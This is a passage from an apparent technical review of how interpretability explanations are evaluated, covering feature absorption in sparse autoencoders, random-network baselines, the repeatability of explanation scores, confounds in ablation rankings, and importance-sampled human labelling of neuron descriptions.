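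Chanin and colleagues then set each active feature to zero in turn and measured how the model's answer changed when it had to name the first letter. Feature 1085, the feature for "short", had by far the largest effect. When they removed only the part of it that pointed in the probe's direction, the effect disappeared. So this feature supplies the model with the first letter, and they say that it has *absorbed* the more general feature.

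Absorption happens because SAE training rewards using few features. Suppose the model represents "short" as the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for "starts with S" and one for everything else about the word. The SAE can use a separate feature for each direction, or a single feature for "short" that includes both. If the sparsity penalty is proportional to the sum of the lengths of the vectors that the active features add, as in Anthropic's 2024 SAEs, the two options compare as follows.

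| | Separate features | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Features that fire on "short" | "starts with S" and "short" | "short" |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Sparsity penalty | 1 + 1 = 2 | √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.41 |

Both options reconstruct the model's state perfectly, but absorption has a lower penalty. Absorption works only because "short" always starts with S. If the specific concept sometimes appeared without the general one, the combined feature would wrongly add the general concept's direction in those cases.

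Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data in which a general concept was present in 25% of the inputs and a specific one in 5%. The SAE learned a clean feature for each concept when the two were independent. But when the specific concept appeared only with the general one, the general concept's feature did not fire if the specific concept was present, so it missed a fifth of the inputs containing the general concept.

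Chanin and colleagues call this low recall, but by the introduction's definitions it is low precision. Every input that activates the feature fits the explanation "the general concept", so the explanation has 100% recall. Its precision is only 80%, because the feature doesn't activate on 20% of the inputs that fit.

The specific feature's examples can also mislead. They all contain "short", so a reader would call it a feature for that word and miss that it also represents the word's first letter. Absorption therefore makes the description of the general first-letter feature too broad and the description of the "short" feature incomplete.

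Absorption is different from *feature splitting*, in which one feature in a small SAE becomes several in a larger one. Chanin and colleagues found an SAE with one feature for words that start with a lowercase "l" and another for words that start with a capital "L". A reader could easily find both and work out the rule. But the exceptions caused by absorption look arbitrary, since nothing about "starts with S" suggests that "short" should be missing.

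To measure how common absorption is, the team looked for words on which the probe was right but none of the features for the letter fired. They counted a case as absorption only if one other feature had a clearly larger effect on the answer than the rest and pointed at least slightly in the probe's direction. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. They think their measure underestimates absorption, because it leaves out cases where several features share the absorption or the general feature fires only weakly. The measure also doesn't work in the later layers, where the model has already moved the letter information to another token.

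Zhang and Wang describe a related problem they call *sharding*, in which two features add nearly the same direction to the model's state but fire in different contexts. In one SAE, a feature fired on "the" 316 times and another fired on possessives, such as "whose", 57 times. They fired together only 7 times. When the researchers added each feature's direction to the model's state in new prompts, the two had very similar effects on its predictions, even though their examples make them look like separate concepts. This pair was carefully chosen, but about a fifth of feature pairs with similar directions fired in mostly separate places.

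Researchers are trying to predict and prevent these problems. *HiPACE* (2026) works out when it's cheaper for an SAE to use one shared feature for several related concepts. (The paper also calls this absorption, although here the general feature replaces the specific ones.) Suppose k kinds of fruit appear together. One "fruit" feature costs a penalty of λ but leaves out what is distinctive about each kind, which adds an error of α² per kind. Separate features cost kλ and leave nothing out. The shared feature is cheaper if λ + kα² < kλ, or

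λ > α²k / (k − 1).

A strong sparsity penalty therefore favours the shared feature, and so does a small difference between the kinds of fruit.

*Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) proposes preventing absorption by hiding some words during training, so that concepts appear together less regularly. The method consistently reduced absorption in SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and a small Pythia model.

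### Checking a feature on new texts

The first-letter task works because a program can list every word that starts with S. For most concepts no such list exists, so Tian and colleagues had a language model imitate each feature's known examples, then tested the feature on the imitations. They didn't give the language model a written description of the feature. In early trials, adding one made the imitations less likely to activate the feature, apparently because the descriptions were sometimes too general.

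They applied this test to an SAE with about a million features, trained on Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 highly interpretable features, 82 (6%) fired on no more than five of their ten new texts. Chance can explain only a few of these. If every feature had the average sensitivity for SAEs of this width, about 0.86, and the ten results were independent, only about ten of the 1,347 would fire on five texts or fewer.

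Bad imitations don't explain the result either. In the human ratings described in the introduction, the judges rated only one of the 62 failed texts as unrelated to the feature's examples. They could also recognize texts that didn't belong, since they rated every text written for a different feature as unrelated or only weakly related.

A high interpretability score therefore doesn't guarantee that a feature fires reliably. Across all the features tested, the correlation between interpretability and reliability was only 0.24. This could be a serious weakness in a feature that appears to detect harmful requests, because its strongest examples might all be harmful requests even if it misses many others.

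The 6% applies only to features that passed two filters. Tian and colleagues required at least 15 activating texts from a sample of 2 million tokens, which excluded rare features. They also required at least 90% of a feature's texts to still activate it when cut to about 20 tokens, which excluded features that depend on a longer context. Of 10,000 features sampled, 2,061 remained. Rare and context-dependent features may well be less reliable, but the study didn't measure this.

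Ten of the 15 examples imitated for each feature were its strongest, and the method for choosing the other five also favoured strong activations. The test therefore mostly measures whether a feature fires on texts that resemble its strongest examples. Any activation above zero counts as firing, so a feature that fires strongly on the originals but barely on the imitations still gets a perfect score. A stricter test would probably find more failures.

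Features were less sensitive in wider SAEs. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million, so the share of new texts that features missed roughly doubled. The comparison is less exact because the filters removed 51% of features from the narrower SAEs and 79% from the widest. If the filters tend to keep simpler, more reliable features, the true decline may be larger. The same trend appeared in seven types of SAE, including Matryoshka SAEs, which were designed to avoid the problems of large SAEs.

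Sensitivity was also lower in SAEs that used fewer features per token. Absorption is also more common in wider and sparser SAEs, so it's a plausible cause of the missed texts, but Tian and colleagues didn't measure how many it accounts for.

*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) examines rare features in TopK SAEs, which may drop out of the highest scores when a text is reworded. A rare feature that fired on a text also fired on a paraphrase of it 69% of the time, or 76% with the paper's proposed repair. But the features also fired on paraphrases of other texts 45% of the time, or 51% with the repair. The gap between the two rates, which shows how well a feature distinguishes its own subject from others, grew only from 24 to 25 percentage points. Most of the improvement in sensitivity seems to have come from making the features fire more often on all texts.

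## Testing explanation scores with untrained networks and repeated sampling

An explanation built on selected examples can score well for reasons that have little to do with the model. The examples may share a pattern that comes from the text. Researchers can check for this by running the same procedure on an untrained network and seeing whether its examples share a pattern just as clearly. The score may also depend on which texts happened to be in the test, which they can check by repeating the procedure with a fresh sample.

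### Readable features in random networks

The BERT study found readable patterns along random directions of a trained model. For *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues randomized the model itself. They took language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained SAEs on five versions of each:

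- the ordinary trained model
- the model with every weight replaced by a random number, keeping the mean and variance of each group of weights
- the same, but with the trained *embeddings* left in place (the vectors that represent each token at the input)
- the model as it was before training began
- a noise control, in which the trained model receives a new random vector for every token, so that the same word looks different each time

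Llama 3.1 70B then described 100 features from each SAE, and Heap and colleagues scored the descriptions with fuzzing and detection. In many settings, the trained and random versions got similar scores, while the noise control stayed close to chance. The control's low score shows that Llama can't find a convincing pattern in every set of examples. The random versions did relatively badly in the smallest models, but their gap with the trained versions narrowed in the larger ones.

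So where do the patterns in a random network come from? Probably from the text. Suppose an input vector x is a sum of a few directions out of a large set, x = Dz + noise, where the columns of D are the directions and most entries of z are zero. If a network multiplies x by a random matrix W, the result is

Wx = (WD)z + W · noise.

The directions have changed, but z is the same, so an SAE can still find it. Real networks also contain nonlinear steps. In small simulations, Heap and colleagues found signs that random networks preserve this kind of structure and may add to it, but they did not determine which effect matters more.

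A random network still passes on which word it has just processed, and the SAE correctly picks this up. Heap and colleagues accept this interpretation. But it would be a mistake to conclude from a high score that the model had learned the concept in the description.

### How many different tokens activate a feature

Heap and colleagues expected the random networks' features to be simpler, so they measured how many different tokens each feature responds to. They added up a feature's activation on each distinct token in its top examples and divided by the total, which gives every token t a share p(t). The *token entropy* is then

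H = −Σ p(t) log p(t).

The entropy is 0 if a single token accounts for all the activation and 3 bits if eight tokens contribute equally.

Entropy tended to be low at every layer of the random networks, so most features responded to one or a few tokens. It rose from layer to layer in the trained models. The noise control had high entropy but poor descriptions. Only the trained models had features that responded to many tokens and still matched their descriptions well.

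One feature from a random version of the largest model could mislead a reader. Its strongest examples all contain the word "small", and Llama described it as responding to adjectives of size, among other things. But the feature fired only on "small", even though the top example also mentions "large dogs". Another feature, from the model before training, fired on "trainers". Its top three texts were about tennis coaches, equipment for medical simulations and running shoes, which share only that word.

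Token entropy is only a rough guide to how abstract a feature is. A feature that fired on "bank" only in text about money would have an entropy of 0, even though the model would need to use the context. The measure also uses only the top examples, so it misses any other tokens that activate the feature weakly.

By contrast, Bricken and colleagues had found that explanation scores clearly separated trained from random one-layer networks, which fits the larger gap that Heap and colleagues saw in small models. Other researchers found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from a trained chess model than from a random one. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is unusual because individual words are rare and already carry meaning, whereas a useful chess concept, such as a fork, needn't correspond to anything rare in the input. Their results cover one family of models, one collection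 of text and one describing model. Without running the comparison, it is therefore hard to predict whether a given score would be higher for a trained network than for a random one.

### Choosing a fair baseline

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis reported brain regions that predicted the emotions in the pictures, because it ran many tests without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem and that researchers should routinely compare their findings with those from a randomized network.

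Besides full randomization, the paper suggests randomizing a single block of the network, rotating its internal states at random, or using a copy from partway through training. Each comparison tests something different. For example, a random network with trained embeddings shows whether a pattern was already present in the embeddings. The paper rightly calls beating a random network a low bar, because it shows that training made a difference but not that the explanation is correct.

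*PhysSAE* (2026) strictly applies the idea to networks trained to solve physics equations. For most of its equations, it compares the trained network with 5 untrained networks and 15 networks trained on other equations. Each network gets its own SAE and the same analysis. A result counts only if it exceeds the comparison group's 95th percentile, which is roughly the second-highest of the 20 values.

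Shuffling a concept's values across the points where the network was evaluated takes less compute, but the study rejects this baseline. Shuffling destroys the smoothness that nearly any network's output would have, so every smooth concept passes easily.

Korznikov and colleagues randomized parts of the SAE instead of the model. Their partly random SAEs were about as good as ordinary ones for making targeted edits to the model's answers, scoring 0.73 compared with 0.72. In a separate test on artificial data with 3,200 known features, four types of SAE each accounted for 71% of the variance. Three of them found only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the fourth found 43%. Nearly all the features found were among the most frequent.

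### Scoring the same features again

Even if a feature reflects something learned, its score may not be repeatable. Van der Ben and colleagues tested this with SAE features from Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model, by changing one part of the procedure at a time.

To vary the examples, the team drew ten at random from the 100 texts that activated a feature most. Google's Gemini Flash described the feature from these ten and scored the description, and the team repeated the whole process five times. They also compared four corpora (the Pile, a web collection called C4, Wikipedia and computer code), two models for writing descriptions, and several wordings of the same description.

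They used four scores. Simulation, detection and fuzzing work broadly as described earlier. For *purity*, a language model rates how clearly each text expresses the described concept, and the score is high if the texts that express it are also the ones that activate the feature most. (*Curve Detectors* uses the same word for something else.)

To summarize how repeatable a score is, they used the *intraclass correlation*, or ICC:

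ICC = σ²(between) / (σ²(between) + σ²(within)).

Here σ²(between) is the variance due to lasting differences between features, and σ²(within) is the variance in one feature's score when the test is repeated. An ICC of 1 means each feature gets the same score every time it is tested, while an ICC of 0 means the scores reflect no lasting differences between features. By convention, values below 0.5 are poor and values above 0.75 are good. The table gives the result for Pythia, then for Apertus.

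| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ten texts | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| The corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| The describing model | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| The wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

A true ICC can't be negative, but an estimate can fall slightly below zero when there is little or no consistent difference between features. For simulation and purity, a feature's score on one draw therefore barely predicted its score on a new draw from the same 100 texts. The low values when the corpus changed are less concerning, since a feature may really behave differently in Wikipedia and in computer code.

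The descriptions hardly changed. For one Pythia feature, all five draws led to nearly the same description, about algebraic equations and variable assignments. Its simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, while its detection score was 0.65 every time. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that the noise comes from the texts used for scoring. The simulation test may also have been noisier than usual. The paper describes it as predicting the activation at each token, but in the printed prompt the model is instructed to give one number per text. If the test ran that way, each correlation was based on far fewer numbers.

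With simulation, the average score over all Pythia features was 0.52 in one draw and −0.12 in another. If the texts had been drawn independently for each of the more than 200 features, the averages should have agreed to within about 0.05. Ranking the five draws by average score also gave the same order for Apertus as for Pythia. This suggests that each draw had something in common across features, perhaps because it took the same ranks from every list of 100.

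The version of the ICC used for draws counts such a shift as inconsistency, so it makes the scores look less repeatable than they are. But a rough calculation from the published averages and spreads suggests that removing the shift would raise the ICC for simulation and purity only to between 0.01 and 0.12, which is still very poor.

### Stable averages and unstable rankings

The average detection score on Pythia stayed between 0.61 and 0.63 in all five draws, because averaging over hundreds of features cancels most of the noise in individual scores. A paper that reported only this average would look reproducible, but the noise would still make it hard to tell which features are the most interpretable.

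Van der Ben and colleagues compared lists of the ten highest-scoring features from different draws. They calculated the *Jaccard overlap* of two lists, which is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one, and then divided it by the overlap expected by chance. For simulation, this ratio was 0.8 on Pythia and 1.0 on Apertus, so the lists had no more in common than random ones. The ratios were 2.1 and 1.0 for detection, and 1.7 and 2.2 for purity. Fuzzing had the highest ratios, at 6.2 and 4.5, but even then only two or three of the ten features were the same.

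This matters whenever a researcher picks the best-explained features for closer study or a figure in a paper, because someone else who repeated the procedure with these tests would usually pick a different set.

Part of the instability comes from the tests being small. Each detection score came from ten activating and ten random texts, so one changed judgment moves it by 0.05, about the typical spread between features. Paulo and colleagues used 200 texts per description. Fuzzing scores averaged between 0.51 and 0.57, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, so there was little real difference between features to measure.

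Repeating a test and averaging the results makes it more reliable. By a standard formula, the average of m independent draws has an ICC of

m · ICC / (1 + (m − 1) · ICC).

A researcher would need about 14 draws on Pythia and 40 on Apertus to reach 0.75 for detection. Simulation and purity would need far more, if they could reach 0.75 at all. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend running several draws before interpreting any scores, and reporting the corpus, sampling method and at least one measure of stability.

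They also estimate that the choice of SAE type explains at most 15% of the variation in any score, much less than the other choices combined, and therefore warn against comparing SAEs across papers. The warning seems right when papers use different corpora or draws. Within one study, comparing averages over hundreds of features tested on the same texts should be safer than you'd expect from the 15% estimate.

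The study used texts of only 32 tokens, one layer per model, three SAEs per model and a single scoring model, so the exact values may not apply elsewhere. It also measures reliability, not validity, and even a feature that fires on "trainers" in an untrained network could easily get the same score every time.

### Features with the largest effects

Researchers often select features by an extreme score too, and similar problems arise. A common score is the *ablation effect*, which is how much the model's loss rises when a feature is set to zero. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the features with the largest effects often depend on the *seed*, the random starting point of the SAE's training. This happens even though the ablation effect measures what the model does, which makes it seem safer than an explanation score.

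Researchers trained several sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the same model with different seeds and checked whether each feature had a close match in another SAE. For GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 features with the largest effects had no match, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random. The top features were less reproducible than average in seven of the ten models tested.

The cause is a few extremely large values, called *massive activations*, that appear in a model's internal state at certain tokens. In the middle layers of these models, they make a single direction account for 70% to 99.9% of the variance. An SAE has to reconstruct this direction, and a TopK SAE can do it in many equally good ways.

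Suppose the SAE has to produce a vector of length 100 along the dominant direction. It could use one feature that points exactly that way, with an activation of 100. Or it could use two features that point mostly sideways, in opposite directions, each with an activation of about 158. Each would contribute 50 along the dominant direction and 150 sideways, and the sideways parts would cancel. If a researcher sets one of the two to zero, the other's sideways part is no longer canceled, and the resulting error is larger than the original vector. The feature looks extremely important, but only because this particular SAE happened to use it to cancel another.

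Delisle and Tan tested this account by removing only the sideways part of each top feature. In four models, this did 88% to 100% as much damage as removing the whole feature. They also added a penalty on the total activation, which favours the single feature (100 against about 316 in the example). On GPT-2, this raised the share of the top 50 features with a match from 6% to 95%. SAEs that combine ReLU with such a penalty, like Anthropic's, didn't have the problem in any model tested.

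The problem didn't affect the two Gemma models, and it is concentrated at the very top of the ranking. Over all features, those with larger effects were slightly more reproducible. The problem also depends on the method of ablation. When Delisle and Tan replaced a GPT-2 feature's activations with other typical non-zero values instead of zero, 83% of the top 50 had a match.

One remedy is to remove the dominant direction before training the SAE and add it back afterwards, which raised the share of matched features to between 73% and 99.5% in the affected models. With an existing SAE, a researcher can instead leave features that partly point along the dominant direction out of the ranking. This excluded at most 4% of features and worked about as well. On GPT-2, the new top 50 features had much smaller effects, averaging 0.013 instead of 0.097, but were more useful. In a test that tried to switch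 the model between "is" and "are" without other changes, five features from the old top 50 never succeeded, while five from the new top 50 succeeded 9% of the time. On Pythia-1.4B, the success rate rose from 0% to 32%.

### When a strong association has little effect

Many researchers select features without intervening on them. They choose the features whose activation correlates most with some behaviour, then use them to change that behaviour. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) show in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that this can pick the wrong features.

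If a model stores the same number in two places but only the second affects its output, the first still predicts the output perfectly across ordinary inputs, even though changing it does nothing. No amount of ordinary data can reveal that only the second matters, because the two numbers never differ. The paper's mathematical result generalizes this point.

One of the examples comes from Gemma 2 9B, which gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Setting the feature with the strongest association to zero barely changed this. Doing the same with the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although this was a much smaller change to the model's internal state. (The researchers chose this example after seeing their results.)

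They suggest estimating the effect from the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in the internal state. If Δ is the change an intervention makes to that state and F is the model's output, the estimated effect is the average of Δ · ∇F over the prompts. This takes one extra backward pass per prompt. They compared this estimate with predictions from a linear *probe*, which fits the output to a feature's activation on ordinary prompts.

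Across four models, the gradient correctly predicted whether removing a feature would raise or lower the output in 91% to 97% of cases where the removal had any effect. The probe was correct in only 17% to 35%, worse than a coin toss, partly because it read only the last token of the prompt. Many features never fired there, so the probe predicted no effect, which Guo and colleagues counted as wrong.

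The gradient was also better than the association score at choosing features. Across 28 model-task pairs, it picked the candidate with the largest real effect 16 times, compared with 3 for the association score. In this test, the researchers pushed each feature by as much as its highest observed activation. At five times that strength, the gradient's estimates were usually far off, so it can't replace a direct test of strong interventions.

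Guo and colleagues show that a feature with a strong association may have little effect. Because they used one published SAE for each model, they do not show whether the features with large effects would reappear in an SAE trained with a different seed.

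## Estimating how well an explanation fits all inputs

Raters who check a description only against the images that activate a unit most measure only recall, so they would accept "animal" for the pet unit in the introduction. Oikarinen and colleagues looked for metrics without this weakness. They expressed 18 metrics, most from earlier studies, in a common form. Each metric compares a unit's activations on all inputs with labels that record whether each input fits the explanation.

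### Removing and adding labels

If an explanation is right, damaging its labels should lower its score. In the *missing labels test*, the researchers delete a random half of the positive labels, which imitates an explanation that is too narrow. In the *extra labels test*, they add positive labels to random inputs until there are twice as many, which imitates one that is too broad. A metric passes if its score drops by more than 0.001 for over 90% of units, both among real units and among simulated ones that match a concept perfectly.

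The table gives the share of real units, from vision and language models, whose score dropped.

| Metric | What it measures | Labels removed | Labels added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | share of activating inputs that fit the explanation | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Precision | share of fitting inputs that activate the unit | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | share of all inputs on which label and unit agree | 23.8% | 70.4% |
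| Balanced accuracy | average of the accuracy on activating inputs and on silent ones | 98.7% | 53.7% |
| AUC | chance that a random activating input fits better than a random silent one | 95.0% | 59.2% |
| Correlation, top-and-random | correlation on a sample that is half top examples | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| Correlation | correlation over all inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| F1 | precision and recall combined | 93.7% | 99.8% |
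| Intersection over union | inputs with both label and activation, divided by inputs with either | 93.6% | 99.8% |

The only metrics that pass are those in the last three rows and two not shown here, cosine similarity and AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve).

Most of the failures occur because units and concepts are often rare. Suppose a unit fires on 100 of 100,000 inputs, and an explanation fits those 100 and also 100 others. The unit doesn't fire on half of the inputs the explanation fits, but the explanation's accuracy is still 99.9%, because it agrees with the unit on the other 99,800 inputs. Its AUC is 0.9995, while F1 drops to 0.67 and the correlation to about 0.71. In the simulations, every metric except recall passed the extra labels test for units that fire on more than 10% of inputs, but sparse autoencoder features fire far less often.

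This is a problem for several tests described in earlier sections. Zimmermann's team used a choice between two photographs, which Oikarinen and colleagues class as close to AUC. Detection amounts to balanced accuracy when half the texts activate the feature and half don't. Both tests can show that an explanation captures something about a unit, but neither is good at exposing an explanation that is too broad. Tests on generated inputs have the opposite bias. They usually count only the generated images as showing the concept, although some other images in the dataset show it too.

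Random labels are an artificial way to damage an explanation, so the researchers also tried real superclasses, such as "animal" for "dog", and got essentially the same results. Passing is still only a minimum requirement. For example, cosine similarity passes even though it changes if someone adds a constant to all of a unit's activations.

A second comparison used units whose correct explanation is known, mainly from the final layers of classifiers. It measured how consistently each metric scored correct explanations above incorrect ones, with 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for guessing. Correlation scored highest, at 0.88. Recall scored 0.67 and top-and-random correlation 0.66, so adding random inputs to the top ones did not improve on using the top ones alone. Oikarinen and colleagues acknowledge that units in the middle of a network may behave differently.

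### Why a uniform sample fails

Recall is popular because raters only have to look at the inputs that activate the unit. The better metrics also need labels for the inputs that don't. In 2025, Oikarinen and colleagues knew of no human study that had used a metric passing both tests.

*Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to run one. The target is the correlation between a unit's activation and the presence of the concept, over the whole dataset. If aᵢ is the activation on image i and cᵢ is 1 when the image shows the concept and 0 when it doesn't, then

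ρ = (1/n) Σ āᵢ c̄ᵢ,

where the bars mean that each list has been standardized, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The correlation is therefore an average, to which every image contributes āᵢc̄ᵢ.

Labelling all 50,000 images in a dataset for one unit and one description would cost about $600. Labelling a random sample would cost less, but images contribute very unequally to the correlation. If one image in 1,000 shows the concept, the standardized label c̄ is about 31.6 for that image and −0.03 for each of the others. A random sample of 180 images would contain no image of the concept 84% of the time, and the correlation would then be undefined.

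### Drawing informative images and correcting for it

*Importance sampling* means drawing the informative inputs more often and then giving them less weight. Write h(x) for the contribution of image x, p(x) = 1/n for its probability in a uniform sample, and q(x) for its probability in the new sample. If each sampled contribution is multiplied by p(x)/q(x), the expected result is

Σ q(x) · h(x)p(x)/q(x) = Σ p(x)h(x) = ρ.

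The q cancels, so the answer is right on average for any q that gives every contributing image some chance of selection.

What q does affect is the noise. The variance of a single draw is

E[(h(x)p(x)/q(x))²] − ρ²,

and only the first term depends on q. An average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average, so this term is at least (Σ |h(x)|p(x))². It reaches that minimum when |h(x)|p(x)/q(x) is the same for every image. Since p is constant, the best rule is to draw each image in proportion to |h(x)|, the size of its contribution.

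To follow this rule exactly, a researcher would already need the labels that the study is meant to collect. Running the model provides half of the information, the activation on every image. For the other half, the team uses SigLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. Scoring the whole dataset takes about 20 minutes on one graphics processor. The researchers then draw 80% of the sample according to the estimated contributions and 20% uniformly. The uniform part allows images that SigLIP scored too low to appear in the sample, and it limits the weight of any image to 5.

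A simpler case with two groups shows how the weights remove the bias. Suppose 27 of 1,000 photographs (2.7%) show a bridge. A model that takes little compute flags 100 photographs as likely bridges. Of these, 18 do show a bridge, and the other nine bridges are among the 900 photographs it didn't flag. A researcher who doesn't know how many bridges are in either group labels all 100 flagged photographs and a random 100 of the rest.

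| Group | Photographs | Drawn | Bridges expected in the draw | Weight p/q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 100 | 18 | 0.001 / 0.005 = 0.2 |
| Not flagged | 900 | 100 | 1 | 0.001 / 0.00056 = 1.8 |

The sample has 19 bridges in 200 photographs, or 9.5%, far above the true share of 2.7%. With the weights, the estimate is (18 × 0.2 + 1 × 1.8)/200 = 2.7%.

The nine bridges that the flagging model missed make the estimate noisier but don't bias it. The estimate falls to 1.8% if the second draw contains no bridges and rises to 3.6% if it contains two. Its standard error is about 1.0 percentage point, hardly better than the 1.1 points of a uniform sample of 200. The standard error would be 0.4 points if the model had flagged all 27 bridges.

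(For a simple average like this one, the correction is exact. A correlation also depends on the mean and standard deviation of the labels. If these come from the same sample, a small bias remains, which shrinks as the sample grows.)

Top-and-random scoring also oversamples strong activations, but it leaves out the weights that would correct for this. As a result, it fails the extra labels test, which ordinary correlation passes. Oikarinen and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that a proper correction would fix the problem.

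### Pooling unreliable raters

The team recruited raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay. Each task showed a description and 15 images, and the rater selected the images that matched the description. The team estimates that raters get about 23% of these judgments wrong.

Errors at this rate are especially harmful when a concept is rare. Suppose three raters label each of 50,000 images, 50 of which show the concept, and the majority vote decides. If errors are independent and equally common in both directions, the majority is wrong for 13% of the images. The positive labels would then include about 43 correct ones and some 6,700 false ones.

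So the team estimates a probability for each image with Bayes' rule. Let π be the probability that the image shows the concept before anyone has rated it, and η the error rate. If k of m raters say yes, the odds that the concept is present are

π/(1 − π) · ((1 − η)/η)^(2k − m).

With η = 0.23, each yes vote multiplies the odds by about 3.3, and each no vote divides them by the same number. If every image starts at a probability of 5%, two yes votes out of three raise it to only 15%, although a majority vote would have recorded a yes. Three yes votes raise it to only 66%.

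SigLIP's estimate for the image can also be the starting probability. If that estimate were 60%, two votes out of three would raise it to 83%. This makes better use of a small number of ratings, but the result is no longer a purely human judgment.

The formula treats all images as equally hard, which they aren't. The researchers also tried a version in which the error rate varies by image, and it did slightly worse. They aren't sure why, but suggest that even nine ratings may be too few to estimate how hard an image is.

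### How much the method saves

The team tested both techniques together in a simulation with 23% label noise and in a real study. In the real study, nine raters judged each of 600 images for ten neurons of the classifier ResNet-50, and the team compared the results with ImageNet's labels.

Choosing images by importance cut the number needed for a given accuracy by a factor of about 13, and pooling the ratings cut the number of raters per image by a factor of about 3. Together they cut the cost by a factor of about 40. Having three raters judge each of 180 images costs $2.16 per description. Based on the real study, the team expected this setup to give an error in the correlation of around 25% with the flat starting probability and 20% with SigLIP's.

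An error of 20% is acceptable for comparing averages over 100 neurons, but rather large for judging any one of them. The conditions were also favourable, because the researchers chose ImageNet classes they considered fairly unambiguous.

How much the sampling helps depends heavily on SigLIP. *Beyond Top Activations* breaks down 2,048 neurons by how well SigLIP detects their concepts. AUC is the chance that SigLIP scores an image with the concept higher than one without it. The last two columns give the average relative error with 180 images.

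| SigLIP's AUC for the concept | Neurons | Uniform sampling | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.6 | 217 | 27% | 27% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 209 | 41% | 35% |
| 0.8 to 0.95 | 204 | 45% | 30% |
| 0.95 to 0.99 | 359 | 51% | 21% |
| above 0.99 | 1,059 | 68% | 9% |

The error falls by a factor of more than seven for about half of the neurons. For the tenth of neurons whose concepts SigLIP can barely detect, the error hardly falls, but it doesn't rise either, presumably because the activations still guide the sampling when the guess about the concept is useless. Replacing SigLIP with CLIP, an older model of the same kind, raised the error by only about 5%, so the exact choice of model matters less than whether such models can detect the concept.

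On the ten test neurons, SigLIP alone was about as accurate as 800 human ratings per neuron with the flat starting probability, while the main study's budget allowed only 540. The researchers recommend using SigLIP alone below about 100 ratings per neuron, combining it with human ratings between 100 and 1,000, and using only human ratings above that. These thresholds come from clear ImageNet classes, which suit SigLIP, so human ratings are probably worthwhile at lower numbers per neuron for textures or unusual combinations of objects.

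### Which descriptions fit best

The main study compared five ways of describing neurons, on 100 random neurons from ResNet-50 and 100 from a vision transformer. It cost $2,160, and would have cost an estimated $90,000 without the two techniques. The table gives the average correlations for both starting probabilities.

| Method | ResNet-50, flat | ResNet-50, SigLIP | Transformer, flat | Transformer, SigLIP |
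|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.126 | 0.180 | 0.102 | 0.245 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.102 | 0.136 | 0.093 | 0.157 |
| INVERT | 0.098 | 0.147 | 0.064 | 0.117 |
| DnD | 0.101 | 0.118 | 0.069 | 0.090 |
| MAIA | 0.088 | 0.099 | 0.056 | 0.126 |

Linear Explanations scored highest in every column. It normally describes a unit as a weighted sum of concepts, but here the researchers limited it to one concept. They think it did best because it was the only one of the five methods designed to fit the whole range of activations. DnD and MAIA, which use language models to write free-form descriptions, did no better than the simpler methods. The researchers attribute this partly to the two methods' focus on strong activations, which makes the descriptions too specific, and partly to uneven quality. Both ran on older language models (Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o), so they might do better with newer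 ones.

The size of Linear Explanations' lead is less certain than the ranking. The method used SigLIP to choose its concepts, so when SigLIP also supplies the starting probabilities, some of SigLIP's outputs count twice, which could favour the method. Averaged over the two models, the lead over CLIP-Dissect is 45% with SigLIP's probabilities but only 17% with the flat ones, where it isn't statistically significant for either model (p = 0.06 and 0.43). The leads over the other three methods are significant with either set of probabilities.

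The ranking gets some support from a separate test, which used the descriptions to find ResNet-50 neurons that could recognize classes from other datasets. Linear Explanations found the best neurons for two datasets and practically tied with CLIP-Dissect on the third.

Explaining every level of activation doesn't guarantee a good fit. The method from La Rosa's team labels five bands of activation separately, but it scored lower than single-concept Linear Explanations in an automated comparison (0.15 against 0.24 on ResNet-50). It had to choose from a fixed set of labelled concepts, which may suit these neurons badly.

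All the correlations are low. With a correlation of 0.2, a description accounts for about 4% of the variance in a neuron's activation. Noise in the labels lowers the correlations somewhat, but the neurons themselves are probably the main reason they are low. One ResNet-50 neuron fired for both trains and invertebrates, so no single concept can describe it well. A few transformer neurons scored above 0.5, including one that seems to respond only to ibexes and mountain goats.

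### Concepts that people can't label, and language models

The method needs raters who can recognize the concept. Crowdworkers may not know a medical or botanical term, which could give simple descriptions an advantage over accurate ones. Agreement between raters in the main study was low, at 0.27 for ResNet-50 and 0.19 for the transformer, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Three of the authors reached 0.77 when they rated images for the ten test neurons. Some of the disagreement came from the descriptions, because MAIA sometimes returned "Undetermined Selectivity".

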